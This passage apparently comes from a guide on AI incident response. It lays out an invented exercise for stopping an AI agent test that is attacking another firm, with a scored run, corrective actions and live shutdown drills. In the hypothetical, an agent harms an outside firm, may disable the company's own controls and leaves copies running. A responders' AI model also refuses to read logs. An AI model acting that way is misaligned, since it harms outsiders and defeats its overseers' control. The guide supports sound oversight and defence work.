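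The following exercise is for the AI company in the Saturday-night case, but the first sign now comes from outside the company, on a Saturday afternoon. The company, times, costs and results are invented for illustration.

The plan's owner runs a functional exercise, and people take part from wherever they are. They know it will take place this month but not on which day. The participants are the answering service, the engineer on call, a security responder, the duty executive and her two deputies, the duty lawyer and a press officer. Controllers play everyone else and begin each call by saying that this is an exercise. One evaluator comes from outside the company and one from inside.

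The objective is for staff to stop a workload that is harming another firm, tell that firm, and keep the workload off until they understand what happened.

| Time | Inject | Decision it forces | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | A logistics firm rings the company's public number to report hostile traffic from its servers | Whether a stranger's unconfirmed report justifies disturbing anyone | By 14:15 the report has reached a person with authority to stop the workload |
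| 14:25 | The traffic comes from an agent test; the research manager says the agent is doing its job and that stopping it would waste $300,000 | Whether to stop first or investigate first | The engineer orders a stop by 14:35, without asking permission |
| 14:45 | The responders' usual AI model refuses to read the logs | Which other tool they can trust with confidential records | By 15:15 they are reading the logs with a tool that keeps them inside the company |
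| 15:10 | The duty lawyer wants to say nothing to the logistics firm until somebody knows the cause | Who decides when to tell the firm | By 16:00, two hours after its call, the firm knows what the company knows |
| 16:30 | An engineer has fixed the flaw the agent used, and the research manager asks to restart the test tonight | What the company has to know before a restart | The duty executive refuses until someone has explained the agent's behaviour and searched for other copies |

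The company decides in advance that it must meet the 15-minute and two-hour marks to pass the exercise. No research supports those exact figures. The first allows for someone who is in the shower, and the second is achievable because the message only has to say that the traffic is the company's, that the company has stopped it, and that it will ring again at six. Both clocks start with the firm's call, so a slow switchboard leaves everyone else less time. The controllers keep to the timetable even if the team falls behind, because a journalist or a regulator wouldn't wait. They would delay only the 14:25 inject, until the engineer had heard about the call.

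### Scoring one run

| Inject | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The answering service tried the duty executive and both deputies, then found the engineer's number and reached her at 14:22 | Failed by 7 minutes |
| 14:25 | The engineer ordered a stop at 14:31 | Passed |
| 14:45 | By 15:05 the responder was reading the logs with a model that she happened to have on her work computer | Passed |
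| 15:10 | The lawyer and the press officer each waited for the other to approve the wording, and the firm heard at 16:50 | Failed by 50 minutes |
| 16:30 | The duty executive, by then reachable, refused the restart at 16:41 | Passed |

The company met three of the five marks but failed because it missed both essential ones. An annual report that gave only the 60% score would not have shown the failure.

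The evaluators then look for causes. The duty executive and both deputies had been at the same colleague's wedding with their phones off. The company could forbid that, but the ban would be hard to enforce. It would be better to make the early steps independent of executives. The 14:45 result was a pass, but it also needs attention because another responder would not have had that model on her computer.

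The plan's owner writes three corrective actions:

- **Reaching the engineer:** Within a week, the head of facilities gives the answering service a single number that rings the engineer on call first. To check it, someone from another team rings the public number on two unannounced weekends and has to reach her within 15 minutes both times.
- **Telling the other firm:** Within 30 days, the chief executive authorises the security responder to make the first call, using three sentences that the lawyers have already approved. The next exercise repeats the inject with every executive and lawyer unreachable.
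- **Reading the logs:** Within 60 days, the head of security installs a vetted model from another developer on the responders' machines. A responder who missed the exercise then has to analyse a realistic log with it.

The owner doesn't allow another agent test until the engineer has answered on both weekends. She also shouldn't conclude too much from the passes, since a different engineer might have given in to the research manager.

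### The live shutdown drill

The engineer passed the 14:25 inject because a controller told her that the agent had stopped. The exercise therefore gave no evidence that her command works, reaches every copy or preserves the logs. The company can learn these things only by shutting something down on its real infrastructure.

It could start 20 copies of a harmless agent on the machines that run its real experiments, and let an outsider choose when to tell the engineer to stop them. A separate team then searches for any copies still running. The drill might count as a pass if all 20 copies stop within ten minutes, the logs are readable and nobody else's work is damaged. Stopping only 19 would be a failure, because in a real incident one remaining agent can go on harming the other firm. It makes sense to hold the first drill on a weekday, with help nearby, and later ones at weekends.

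The automatic stop needs its own live test, in which the harmless agent does something forbidden, such as contacting a company-owned decoy server, and nobody on call intervenes. The company should also practise having its cloud provider cut off the machines, in case an agent has disabled the company's own controls. Zhang and colleagues point out that providers can suspend the hardware a system depends on. But a provider that has never had such a request may spend an hour checking that it is genuine.

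The drill should also include the restart. If the engineers can save the test's progress and resume it cheaply, a stop might cost $3,000 instead of $300,000. With a possible loss of $1 million, she should then stop the test when she thinks the alarm is more than 0.3% likely to be real, compared with 30% before. Making the restart cheaper may increase her willingness to stop the test more than encouragement would.

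Governments can discuss the most drastic measures in a tabletop exercise, but they can't hold a live drill for them. Gruetzemacher's framework for severe incidents includes shutting down networks, data centres and even power supplies, which could kill people who depend on them. He argues that governments would be more willing to act if supplies of food, medicine and backup power could survive the shutdown. Planners can check those supplies without switching anything off.
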